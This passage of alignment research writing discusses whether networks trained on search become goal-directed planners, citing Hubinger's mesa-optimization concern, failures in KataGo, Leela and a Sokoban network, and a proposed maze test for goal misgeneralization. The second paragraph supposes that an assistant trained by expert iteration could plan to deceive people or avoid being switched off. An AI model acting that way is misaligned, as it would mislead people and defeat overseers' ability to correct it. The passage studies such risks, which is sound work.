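A network trained on a search doesn't necessarily become a searcher with its own goals. The training target contains the search's conclusion, and the network can reach that conclusion by any method that works. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough for perfect play in noughts and crosses, so training doesn't need to produce an optimizer there. That would still be true if the teacher were a tree search. The Sokoban network, however, learned to plan without a search to imitate, so whether a network had a search teacher is a poor guide to whether it plans.

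The risk also depends on what the system searches over. A Go program searches over moves, and nothing in its training rewards the network for representing people, money or its own survival. Using expert iteration to train an assistant that runs a business would raise different concerns, because the assistant's plans could include deceiving somebody or avoiding being switched off.

The failures found so far also differ from the one that Hubinger and colleagues feared most, the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. KataGo loses ring-shaped groups because it misjudges whether they are safe, but it still appears to be playing to win. Leela's network misses sacrifices because its last layers favor moves that are too cautious for those positions. The closest case is the Sokoban network, which chose a longer route that had a head start, but this wasted only a few steps.

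Researchers could test for the more serious failure directly. On AXRP, Hubinger described training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then testing it on larger mazes with the arrow elsewhere. The agent might go to the exit, go to the arrow or get lost. If it learned to plan as the Sokoban network did, researchers could also use probes to see which destination it planned to reach before it moved, then change the plan to check whether the plan controlled the agent's choice.
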